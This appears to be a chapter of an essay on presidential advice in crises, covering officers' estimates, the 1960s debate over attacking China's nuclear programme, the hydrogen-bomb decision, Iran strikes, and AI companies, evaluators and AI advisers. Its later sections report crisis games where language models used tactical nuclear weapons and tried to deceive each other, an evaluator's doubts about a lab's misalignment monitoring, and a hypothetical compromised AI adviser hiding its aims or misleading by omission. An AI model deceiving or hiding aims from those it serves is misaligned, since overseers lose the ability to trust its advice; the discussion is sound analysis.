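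Surveys measure what soldiers think about force in general. In *The Character and Origins of Military Attitudes on the Use of Force* (2022), Tyler Jost, Kaine Meshkin and Robert Schub explain these attitudes largely by who joins the military, which they called selection in the title of an earlier draft. A survey of 999 civilians and 200 veterans, reported in PsyPost's *The more combat experiences that veterans endure, the less hawkish*, found that the veterans were more hawkish than the civilians, but that veterans who had seen more combat were less hawkish than those who had seen less. Most of the veterans had been enlisted soldiers, who don't brief presidents.

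Combat experience seems to matter for leaders too. In *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, Horowitz and Stam found that heads of government who had served in the armed forces but never fought were among the most likely to start conflicts. It therefore helps to know what kind of service an adviser or president has had.

An officer can be more hawkish than a civilian and still give more cautious advice. Suppose both think a strike would cause a loss of 20. The civilian thinks a successful strike would avert a loss of 100 and gives it a 50 per cent chance of working, and so would strike if p were above 40 per cent. The officer takes the danger more seriously and puts the averted loss at 130, but has studied the target and gives the strike only a 35 per cent chance. The officer's threshold is therefore higher, at 20 / (0.35 × 130), or about 44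 per cent.

Now suppose the war has begun. Both countries have already suffered much of the loss, so the added loss from a bigger attack is only 10. The civilian still gives the attack a 50 per cent chance and has a threshold of 20 per cent. The officer thinks heavy force works better than light force, gives the attack a 60 per cent chance, and has a threshold of 13 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how Betts's two findings and the surveys could all be right.

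### Where the advice comes from

Armed forces have to be ready for the worst case, and this affects their estimates as well as their plans. In December 1960 the CIA thought China might test a nuclear device in 1963. Two months later Air Force planners warned that a test "may occur in late 1961", according to Burr and Richelson's document collection, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001). They were three years too early. But in December 1962, when the CIA drafted an estimate that a test was more likely some years after 1963, the Air Force dissented and predicted 1963 or 1964. This time the Air Force was right, so a president can't simply discount the most pessimistic service.

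Officers also learn to value the initiative, because the side that moves first chooses the time and place, while the defender has to guard everything. This argument will sound especially strong if an AI might soon copy itself to other countries. It may be correct, but it doesn't help the president judge whether the threat is real.

A plan that already exists has an advantage over a better idea that nobody has worked out. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II, hoping to keep France and Britain out of the war, told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole German army east against Russia. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and the army went west. FIU's *Advisory Influence in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2023) describes research on a sample of presidential deliberations between 1947 and 1988, in which advisers who prepared more had more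 influence. The Pentagon has thousands of people who write plans, far more than the State Department, and the science adviser's office has even fewer than State.

Advisers influence a president's choice by deciding which options to list. In the winter of 2019–20, Pentagon officials reportedly gave President Trump the option of killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani partly to make the other options look moderate. They were stunned when he chose it. Advisers can also influence the choice by leaving options out, for example by listing five kinds of strike but not the option of waiting.

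But officers know better than most civilians what force cannot do. They know how many aircraft will break down, how often bombs miss, and who will have to go back if the first attack fails. In the American debate about China's nuclear programme, an unlikely person raised these limits.

### China's bomb: who wanted to attack

Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to reconstruct the debate of 1963 and 1964 over attacking China's nuclear facilities. The pressure for an attack came mainly from civilians, starting with President John F. Kennedy. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 his national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA's director that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to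 act. The head of the arms control agency later remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the facilities, since there were only a couple of them.

In February Paul Nitze, a civilian official at the Pentagon, asked the Joint Chiefs how the United States might persuade or force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force and acting chairman, replied on 29 April. LeMay had directed the firebombing of Japan, and six months earlier he had urged Kennedy to bomb Cuba. The chiefs' report listed measures from diplomacy and sabotage to blockade, air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon on one selected target. But in his covering memo LeMay called it "unrealistic to use overt military force". He wrote that China might sign a treaty under attack and then break it, that it might retaliate, and that the rest of the world would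 be hard to convince. He thought the Chinese might give way quickly instead of escalating if the Soviet Union approved.

Nitze had asked LeMay how to make China keep a promise, and bombing is poorly suited to that. LeMay might have been more enthusiastic if Nitze had asked only how to delay the weapon. Even so, LeMay was the most famous hawk in the American armed forces, and he gave his civilian superiors less encouragement than they wanted.

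The administration kept exploring action against China's nuclear programme. In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against it or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said China would become more restrained once it had nuclear weapons, because countries without them shouted loudest. On 31 July another Pentagon civilian, William Bundy, asked the chiefs to plan a conventional attack that would do the most damage and cause the longest delay.

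The plan the chiefs finished in mid-December needed so many flights that they suggested looking at a nuclear attack on the same sites. Burr and Richelson think officials ignored this proposal. The chiefs' orders had changed since April from judging whether force made sense to working out how to make it succeed. They had not become more eager for war, but planners who are told to guarantee a result tend to ask for more force.

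Taiwan also proposed a commando raid. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, brought the idea to Washington in September 1963. Kennedy asked whether anyone could fly 300 to 500 men to a site as distant as Baotou, in northern China, without losing the planes. After the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs two years earlier, he wanted no more operations "based more on hope than on realistic appraisals". The CIA and Taiwan still agreed to study the idea, and in November Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave his colleagues a paper on unconventional warfare.

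### China's bomb: the case against

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, was the first person on the civilian side to analyse in detail what a Chinese bomb would change and what an attack would achieve. In his first study, finished in 1963, he argued that the bomb would not alter the balance of power in Asia. China would be unable to strike America for years, while already being within range of American weapons, so Beijing would want a bomb mainly to deter an attack on its own territory and would be careful not to invite one. He expected the main damage to be political, as China's neighbours lost confidence in American protection, and thought that firm assurances could limit it. According to a summary quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), the United States needed "no change" in its policies.

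Robert Johnson's second study, in April 1964, compared four ways of attacking. An American air raid would need too many flights to destroy the targets completely. The CIA had no agents in China who could carry out an attack on the ground. Taiwan could not carry out an air raid alone, and nobody would believe that America had not helped. A team of 100 Taiwanese saboteurs could do great damage but not destroy a whole plant, and it would have to hit several plants at almost the same time.

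Even a successful attack would delay China's nuclear programme by perhaps four or five years. China would rebuild, probably underground and with better air defences. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and the United States might not know where all the targets were. An attack would, however, remove India's immediate reason for building a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. Robert Johnson concluded that the threat was not serious enough to justify an attack, except possibly as part of a response to Chinese aggression. In terms of the strike rule, he thought his superiors had set D and s too high and C too low.

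McGeorge Bundy and a colleague complained that a paper summarising Robert Johnson's first argument "defused the issue too much". George Rathjens of the arms control agency later argued that Johnson had underrated the Chinese bomb. Rathjens reasoned that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China, so even a small Chinese arsenal might frighten Washington.

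By September 1964 satellite photographs showed a test tower at Lop Nur, in China's western desert. On 15 September Bundy, the secretaries of state and defense and the director of the CIA, none of them a serving officer, met to decide what to do. They preferred letting the test go ahead to "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and would consider attacking the sites only if the United States and China were already fighting. They also wanted to ask Moscow once more about acting together. President Lyndon Johnson approved this the same day. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that Chinese weapons had "no importance" for either of their countries.

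The president had other reasons for restraint. He was running for election as the candidate of peace, and he did not want the conflict in Vietnam to become a war with China. He received a short summary of the conclusions of Robert Johnson's study, but he may never have seen the full version. Instead of bombing, his government prepared the public. On 29 September the State Department announced that a Chinese test might be near, so that the news would be less of a shock. This was a no-regret action, a step that makes sense whichever explanation proves true.

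### What happened after the test

China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. In late August the CIA had judged that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year. Its analysts assumed that China would use plutonium from a reactor they believed was at Baotou, and calculated that the reactor could not have made enough. American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the explosion, which showed that the bomb contained uranium. The uranium came from a plant at Lanzhou that Robert Johnson had called "incomplete and possibly incompleteable". The plant had been producing weapons-grade uranium since January. If Kennedy's commandos had raided only Baotou, they would have risked a war and left the Lanzhou plant untouched.

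*The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) reports that just before China's first nuclear test in 1964, a Pentagon office forecast that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might mean 100 million American deaths. Analysts at RAND and the State Department's intelligence bureau had expected China to be cautious, and their forecast was much more accurate. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and Richard Nixon visited Beijing within eight years. Most of Asia did not panic after the test, although Taiwan's leader demanded an attack.

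The fear of proliferation proved partly right. Japan did not build a bomb, but India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan followed in 1998. A delay of four or five years might have slowed India, though an attack might have convinced other governments that they needed a bomb before somebody attacked them. Burr and Richelson think an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. The record supports their judgement, though "undoubtedly" is too strong for something that never happened.

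The case for restraint depended on deterrence, which still worked because a small Chinese arsenal left the much larger American one intact. The same may not be true of AI. An adviser who says that a rival's superintelligence would be as tolerable as the Chinese bomb has to explain why the superintelligence could not disable American forces. Robert Johnson asked what the rival could do with the weapon before he asked how to destroy it, and that method applies to AI better than his conclusion does.

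### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Before the strikes on Iran, military and intelligence advisers gave the president different answers because they were addressing different questions. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and its supreme leader had not authorised one. She also said that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without such weapons. In June General Michael Kurilla, the commander of American forces in the Middle East, told Congress that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb in about a week if it decided to hurry. He had given the president a wide range of military options.

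Both statements could be true. Gabbard was describing Iran's intentions, and Kurilla was describing how fast it could produce material for a weapon if it decided to build one, which it had not. Building the weapon and fitting it to a missile would take much longer, up to three years according to press reports of the intelligence assessment. A president who wanted to act would find Kurilla's estimate of a week more persuasive. Trump said of Gabbard's testimony, "I don't care what she said", and added that he thought Iran had been very close to a bomb. On 22 June American bombers dropped fourteen of the largest conventional bombs in the arsenal on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, while a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan.

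The advisers then disagreed about how much damage the strikes had done. Trump said that they had "obliterated" the sites. The Chairman, General Dan Caine, spoke of extremely severe damage but said that a final assessment would take time. A leaked early report from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated, with low confidence, that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months. The CIA's director said that Iran would need years to rebuild key facilities, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years. Inspectors could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Caine declined to judge the damage himself, because the military does not "grade our own homework". In August the defense secretary dismissed the general who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, which probably discouraged his successor from reporting disappointing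 results.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign against Iran. In the days before, several American news organisations reported that Caine had warned the president about a long conflict, limited stocks of munitions and a lack of support from allies. Trump denied that Caine opposed a war and said the general thought the United States would win easily. After the campaign began, officials reportedly told congressional staff in closed briefings that they had no intelligence that Iran was planning to attack American forces first. If so, the strikes were preventive, regardless of how they were justified in public.

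Caine's reported warnings would fit Betts's pattern of caution before a war, and Kurilla's options partly fit it too, since a commander can offer a plan without recommending it. Their jobs may also explain the difference, because a regional commander concentrates on one enemy, while the Chairman has to consider where else the same missiles might be needed. But accounts of private advice come from people with reasons to leak it, so this evidence is much weaker than the documents on China. Betts's finding that military objections carry great weight evidently has exceptions.

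### An AI as the target

Before the attack on Fordow, two American defence analysts had studied that one site for about 15 years, and engineers had developed and tested a bomb for such targets. American officials still disagreed afterwards about whether the attack had set Iran's nuclear programme back by months or years. There is little doctrine for attacking an AI system, nobody has tested a damage estimate against a real case, and experts don't agree on what success would look like.

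The president is therefore particularly likely to mistake the chance of destroying a target for the chance of stopping the threat, which is the s in the strike rule. Data centres are large and fragile, so a general could honestly say that a strike has a 95 per cent chance of destroying one. If destroying it has a 30 per cent chance of stopping the threat, s is about 28 per cent, and with the earlier costs the president should strike only if p is above about 70 per cent. The armed forces supply the 95 per cent figure and know it well. The 30 per cent figure has to come from people who understand the AI, and nobody in the usual chain of military planning is responsible for it.

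The military's existing plans will probably be for something else, such as crippling a rival's power grid or air defences in a war. Planners could adapt them to a data centre within hours, and the president would then see a detailed plan for bombing beside a vague proposal for talks or a shutdown. In 1963 the State Department took months to produce an analysis that could compete with the military's plans. An AI crisis may not leave that much time, so somebody would have to write a detailed plan for talks or a shutdown in advance.

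It would also be hard to know when to stop. After China's test, the Americans worked out what kind of bomb it was from a few days' study of radioactive dust. But a rival's AI that goes quiet after a strike may be destroyed, damaged or hidden in another building. If the first attack seems to have failed, Betts's cases suggest that officers who were doubtful about starting will now want to hit harder, and their advice will look reasonable because each further step is a smaller commitment than the first. The president would do better to ask the Chairman before the first strike what signs of success to expect within a week, and what the Chairman would recommend if they did not appear.

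## Advice from scientists, AI companies and AI systems

The armed forces can tell a president how likely a bomb is to destroy a data centre, but someone else has to judge what the AI inside can do and whether losing the building would stop it. Scientists, the companies that build AI, or AI systems themselves could give that advice. One of the fullest records of a president taking scientific advice about a weapon not yet built dates from the winter of 1949–50, when Harry Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb.

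### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

In early September 1949 American instruments picked up what Time's *A Matter of Energy* calls "indisputable evidence" of the first Soviet atomic explosion. Some officials doubted that it was a bomb. Gordon Arneson, who handled atomic affairs at the State Department, recalled in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, thought a Soviet plant had blown up. A panel that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer examined the evidence and had no doubt that it was a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime American project, had expected the Soviet Union to need about 20 years.

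Lewis Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. He wanted to answer with a "quantum jump" to the "Super", a bomb that would use an atomic explosion to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and might be hundreds of times more powerful than existing bombs. *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes how Strauss raised the idea over lunch with Admiral Sidney Souers, the secretary of the National Security Council. Souers then found that Truman, who had been president for more than four years, seemed to know nothing about the Super. Truman wanted more information quickly.

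Two well-known physicists were already promoting the Super, a proposed hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller had worked on the idea at Los Alamos for years, and Ernest Lawrence ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley. In October, Lawrence and his colleague Luis Alvarez visited Los Alamos, where scientists were still far from knowing whether the fusion reaction was possible. They flew on to Washington anyway and lobbied officials and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. They wanted a new reactor to make tritium, a form of hydrogen that the bomb seemed to need. Lawrence soon named Alvarez director of the reactor project, although the Atomic Energy Commission had not yet taken a position on the Super.

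The Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, for their opinion. Eight of the nine met on 29 and 30 October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was absent but had sent a cautious letter that leaned reluctantly towards the Super. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that none of those present would endorse a high-priority programme to build the Super. They gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked, and that it might take many tests. They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and recommended making more material for atomic bombs and adapting the bombs for the battlefield.

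They also objected on moral grounds. Six members wrote that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever build it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop such weapons. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test without inspectors, and could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had.

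The commissioners then voted three to two against developing the Super at that time. The two dissenters, Strauss and Gordon Dean, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control and develop the weapon if that failed.

Supporters argued mainly that the Soviet Union might build a hydrogen bomb whatever America did. In November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called a Soviet monopoly "intolerable". They thought an American bomb might deter war, and that this outweighed any moral objection. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) added that the Kremlin would not believe an American promise not to build the bomb, and that breaking the promise later might look like a declaration of hostility. McMahon saw no moral difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage.

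The scientists and the chiefs were closer than they sounded. By January the chiefs saw no need for a crash programme and mainly wanted to find out whether the bomb was feasible. Oliver Buckley, who had signed the advisory committee's majority statement, also favoured careful research and opposed a public promise to give up the bomb. But the scientists had no chance to answer the chiefs' January paper. Johnson sent it straight to Truman, according to Oxford University Press, and when the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, asked to show it to Oppenheimer, Truman ruled that it was confidential advice to the president.

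Truman had asked Johnson, Lilienthal and Secretary of State Dean Acheson for a joint recommendation. On 31 January 1950 they agreed on one, though Lilienthal argued against it to the end, and took it to the White House. In Arneson's account, Truman asked only one question, "Can the Russians do this?", and they all said yes. Lilienthal began to explain his objections, but Truman cut him off. Lilienthal timed the meeting at seven minutes. Arneson believed that Truman had made up his mind long before and would have gone ahead whatever they recommended.

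Truman said publicly only that he had told the Atomic Energy Commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). In early March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

### The design that did not work

Truman had committed the country to a weapon that none of his advisers could confirm was possible. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950), written that August, states that it was "still impossible to say" whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible. Calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others had shown that Teller's design would need far more tritium than he had assumed, and that the reaction would probably die out even then. In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found a method that instead used radiation from an atomic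 bomb to compress the fuel in a separate stage. The United States tested a device that used this method on 1 November 1952. It exploded with a force of 10.4 megatons and vaporised an island, according to *This Day In History*.

The advisers' odds were therefore right, but for a reason none of them could have given in 1949. The committee, the Commission, Strauss and Teller had all put the chance of success at better than even. Their estimates all depended on the same small body of theoretical work at Los Alamos, so by the logic of the Bayes example they counted as little more than one estimate. Truman might still have seen them as agreement among four sources that disagreed about everything else.

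Herbert York, who had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory and so was not a natural opponent of the bomb, judged in hindsight in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically correct. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Both could be right, since the United States might have been safe without the Super for some years even if Stalin had pressed on. Funding research into whether the bomb was possible was easy to defend given what Truman knew in January, but the all-out order in March was a much larger bet on the same unproven design.

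### Why the president could not tell science from morality

Strauss and the committee gave similar odds that the bomb would work but made opposite recommendations, so their disagreement was about what it would do to the world. A president who asked them only whether it would work would not have learned about that disagreement.

The scientists' wording made their estimate of the bomb's chances harder to see. The committee wrote in its main report that the bomb had a better than even chance of being developed. In an attached statement, six of its members wrote on the same day that it was "by no means certain that the weapon can be developed at all". Both statements fit a probability of, say, 60 per cent, but someone who read only the attached statement, where the six made their moral case, would have inferred a much lower probability.

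A moral argument can depend on a technical estimate that is still changing. On 9 November the commissioners warned Truman that about ten of these bombs might dangerously pollute the earth's atmosphere. Sixteen days later Strauss told him that new studies had raised the estimate to many hundreds. If ten bombs could poison the world, it would hardly matter who dropped them, but if it took hundreds, the bomb was closer to other weapons in this respect, though still horrible.

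The commissioners tried to separate facts from judgements. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949) lists eleven technical premises, which it describes as demonstrable, separately from seven general considerations. But one of the technical premises, that the Soviet Union could probably build the bomb about as fast as the United States, was an intelligence judgement. Strauss sensibly proposed that the Commission advise on feasibility, the Defense Department on military value and the State Department on diplomacy. He then gave his own opinion on military value, and included among his premises that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to have moral objections.

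The military did surprisingly little analysis of the new bombs' military value. Paul Fine, on the Commission's staff, estimated that unless the bombs were very large, they would devastate scarcely more area than the atomic bombs that the same materials and plants could produce. The Commission's representatives wanted the Pentagon's own estimate, but its first draft, in late December, added little to the chiefs' November conclusions. In the terms of the strike rule, people were arguing fiercely about the weapon's chance of working, although nobody had properly estimated its value.

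Acheson tried harder than most to understand both sides. He had worked closely with Oppenheimer on an earlier plan for international control and was fond of him. According to an oral history at the Truman Library, he also talked at length with Lilienthal and James Conant, another scientist on the committee. After listening to Oppenheimer for an hour and a half, he told Arneson that he could not follow the argument, and asked how anybody could persuade a "paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. This was a good political objection, but it didn't answer the committee's technical points.

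Each side also thought emotion was shaping the other's scientific judgment. John Manley, the committee's secretary, thought Teller's enthusiasm had distorted his estimate of the odds. Ulam suspected that some opponents were reacting against Teller's constant advocacy. Truman had no way to check whether either man was right.

Hewlett and Duncan conclude that by going beyond technical objections, the scientists gave up their immunity as technical advisers. That seems a little unfair, because the Commission had asked whether the country would use such a bomb and what it would be worth. But they did suffer for it. McMahon said they had strayed far outside their competence. In 1954, at a hearing on whether Oppenheimer could be trusted with secrets, a lawyer pressed him on whether the committee had opposed only a crash programme or the bomb itself. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that he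 conceded that the majority's statement opposed the programme. He lost his security clearance. Scientists who remember this may keep their moral views out of their reports but let those views influence their technical estimates, where a president is less likely to notice them.

It would be safer for the president to ask scientists for an estimate and a recommendation separately. A scientist could write down the chance that a rival's AI can disable early-warning radars before anyone asks what the president should do, then give a recommendation and the reasons for it on a second page. If the estimate changes after the recommendation is known, the president should ask why.

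### Companies that own the expertise

Most members of Oppenheimer's committee were academics, Los Alamos was a government laboratory, and the government decided who could see its secrets. The position is largely reversed with AI, because the companies have the people, the models and the records, and officials often need the companies' cooperation to get access to them. Egan and colleagues add that these companies lack the national security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage risks to the country as a whole.

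Advisers have had conflicts of interest before. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory stood to gain a large project from the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, but he did not own the bomb and could not have lost his business if it turned out to be dangerous.

Whether a company has reason to exaggerate a danger or play it down depends on the threat. It may benefit from alarm about a rival, but if its own model is suspected, it will at least want its lawyers to read the logs first. A competitor may be quick to suggest that the model is to blame. A company that wants to keep selling abroad may prefer that nobody use the word "superintelligence". People at these companies need not be lying, since someone who has spent ten years building a system can sincerely believe that it is safe, or that it is about to change the world.

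A company's denial is therefore worth something, but not as much as it might seem. Suppose that after an attack of unknown origin, officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that a particular laboratory's model is responsible. If the model is innocent, the company will deny responsibility 95 per cent of the time. If the model is guilty, the company will still deny it 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because nobody there has noticed yet, as at OpenAI in the first days after the Hugging Face break-in. After a denial the chance that the model is responsible is

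0.5 × 0.40 / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 30 per cent

These figures are illustrative, but they show the value of letting outsiders search the records themselves. If that cut the 40 per cent to 5, a denial would leave only a 5 per cent chance. A confession needs much less checking, because a company seldom gains by blaming its own product for an attack.

A president should also consider how directly an adviser knows the technology. In January 1950 Truman heard from Lilienthal, a lawyer, but not from Ulam, whose calculations would later show that the hydrogen bomb design was failing. The chief executive of an AI company similarly has less direct knowledge of a model's latest behavior than the researchers who work on it. Those researchers may disagree with one another or with the chief executive, and may fear losing their jobs if they say so. Egan and colleagues want Congress to give more protection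 to AI employees who report dangers.

### What the government can judge for itself

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, is the government's main civilian office for testing advanced AI. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. Its staff test models for abilities such as hacking and helping to make biological weapons, largely through voluntary agreements with the developers. In November 2025 Egan and colleagues recommended putting it in charge of AI risks across the government and funding it adequately. They also wanted officials to draft a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case the voluntary agreements proved inadequate.

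The centre could be very useful in the first days if its staff already knew the model, because they could say whether the attack resembled anything they had seen in their tests. If they had never had access to the model, they would start from the company's description of it, like everyone else.

The NSA employs mathematicians and hackers, works on classified networks and collects intelligence on foreign programmes, so it can compare an attack with secrets that no company has seen. The December cryptography disclosure was well within its expertise, but judging whether an AI is pursuing a goal of its own is not, because that requires understanding how training shapes a model's behaviour, which researchers at the companies study far more than codebreakers do.

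So the government can check some claims well and others hardly at all. It would help if the science adviser told the president which were which, for example that the NSA had reproduced the attack on the radar software, but that the government had only the company's word that the model could not copy itself.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Independent evaluators might fill part of this gap. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, would have access much like that of its own employees. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models behave or what happens inside them. Each examines an agreed area and publishes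 its own findings, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

The comparison with banks is useful but overstates the evaluators' power. A bank examiner works for the government and can use legal powers if the bank resists. METR's staff are inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, and their main power is to publish. Publication takes time, which a president may not have. The government could arrange beforehand for some of these evaluators to hold security clearances and brief officials directly in an emergency.

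METR's first big disagreement with Anthropic shows what such people can contribute. Anthropic had reported that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. In a review published on 20 October, METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

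A briefing might shorten this to "the company and the independent evaluator agree that the risk is low", which would be accurate but badly misleading. If a model is safe because it is weak, the assurance no longer holds once the company trains a stronger one, and in an AI emergency the model that matters may be only days old. If the methods wouldn't detect a higher risk, a clean result is little evidence of safety, just as the failure to find a plutonium plant in Syria was little evidence that none existed unless somebody knew how good the search had been.

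METR also works inside both companies. If it uses the same methods to assess each one and reassures the president about both, the two opinions are not fully independent. No evaluator has this kind of access to a secret programme in another country.

### Language models in crisis games

A president could also ask an AI system for advice. Researchers have tried to find out what it would advise by having language models, the technology behind chatbots, play crisis games.

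*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game at George Mason University in December 2023. In the game, an American destroyer breaks down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese ships stop others from helping it. A team of people played the committee of deputies to the cabinet-level officials on the National Security Council. OpenAI's GPT-4, with no special training, played the same committee separately. Staff from the university's National Security Institute played China against each of them.

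The human team threatened force, launched cyberattacks, imposed broad sanctions and escorted ships through the strait. GPT-4 mostly recommended defensive measures and high-level talks. China backed down against the human team, but against GPT-4 it attacked the Kinmen and Matsu islands as a first step towards invading Taiwan. The human team had decided it could not defend those islands, so its tough signals may have worked partly because China did not know this.

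This was a single game with Americans playing China, and some of them were present for the human team's discussions, so it can't show that an AI's caution invites attack. GPT-4 also left some questions unanswered and kept to its original priorities while the human players changed theirs. It was most useful for the range of its ideas. It suggested evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and ways to counter Chinese propaganda, none of which the human team had considered. The players said afterwards that they would often have adopted such ideas if someone had proposed them.

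In a larger comparison, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and asked language models to simulate teams facing the same choices. The models and the people broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices varied with the model used and how the researchers set up the task. When the researchers had a model write out a discussion among the players, the discussion was unrealistically harmonious. Describing all the simulated players as pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change their choices. A president who asked such a model to represent a range of advisers would have heard little difference between them.

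In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. They tried to deceive each other and reasoned about what their opponents believed.

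GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most when the rules set a deadline. It was restrained and lost every game without one, but became far more aggressive and won three-quarters of its games when it had one. An official who tells a model that the president must decide by midnight may therefore change the advice it gives.

The evidence on whether AI advisers are dangerously hawkish is mixed. GPT-4 was more cautious than the people in the George Mason game. Payne's models played against each other, with no human teams for comparison, and a model told to lead a country through a simulated crisis may treat it as a game to win. Its choices there don't show that it would recommend a nuclear strike to a real president who asked for advice. Companies have since replaced all these models with stronger ones, but the advice will probably still depend heavily on the model, the instructions and the setup.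 An answer to one wording of a question is therefore weak evidence of what the same model would advise if someone worded it differently.

### Asking an AI about an AI

If the threat is an AI, a further problem is that an AI adviser may be related to it. If a runaway system began as an American laboratory's model, the assistant on a White House computer might be the same model with different instructions. It could share the runaway system's faults, including any hidden aims that METR and others have no sure way to detect. Even if the assistant were loyal, an opponent that had stolen a copy could ask it the president's likely questions and see the likely answers in advance.

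An AI adviser working for the other side would probably sound just like an honest one. The president would then learn nothing from its assurance that the foreign system is harmless, for the same reason that analysts should have learned almost nothing from Iraq's explanation of its aluminium tubes. A compromised adviser could also mislead the president without lying, by leaving out one option or putting the most alarming intercept first.

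Asking several AI models helps less than it seems to. Suppose three models each give the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time. The majority is wrong in only about 10 per cent of cases if their mistakes are independent, but in 20 per cent, the same as a single model, if they always make the same mistakes. Real models are somewhere in between, since their developers train them on much of the same text and by similar methods.

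A question sent to an AI model on a company's servers would reveal to the company what the president is worried about, and an intruder in its network might read it. The model might also refuse to answer, as the leading commercial ones did when Hugging Face investigated its July break-in. The White House would want a version without the usual safety filters, running on government computers with no outside connection, and would need to arrange this before a crisis.

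Even so, a president would probably be wrong to refuse AI advice altogether. AI saved the Hugging Face investigators days of work, and a fast software attack may not leave a president that long. Some questions about an advanced AI may also be too hard for any person to answer in time. And if AI were banned in the Situation Room, analysts, companies and foreign governments would still use it to prepare what they sent there, so the president would be relying on AI without knowing where it had been used.

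Relying on an AI's advice is much less risky if people can check it. An AI can point to the line of code that let an intruder in, and an engineer can look at that line. It can also flag that two intelligence reports probably come from the same source, list explanations that nobody has considered, or find the step in a strike plan that depends on an untested assumption. Officials can check each of these even if they don't trust the AI. They can't do that with a claim that a rival's AI has no hostile aims, or with an unexplained recommendation to strike.

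For those larger questions, officials could at least test in advance how an AI adviser tends to respond. They could give it the same crisis several times, swapping the countries' names, adding or removing a deadline, and attributing the dangerous model to the adviser's own developer or to a competitor, to see whether its advice changed. They would have to invent the crises, because the models' training data already includes how Cuba, Iraq and the hydrogen bomb turned out.

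## How competing advice becomes one decision

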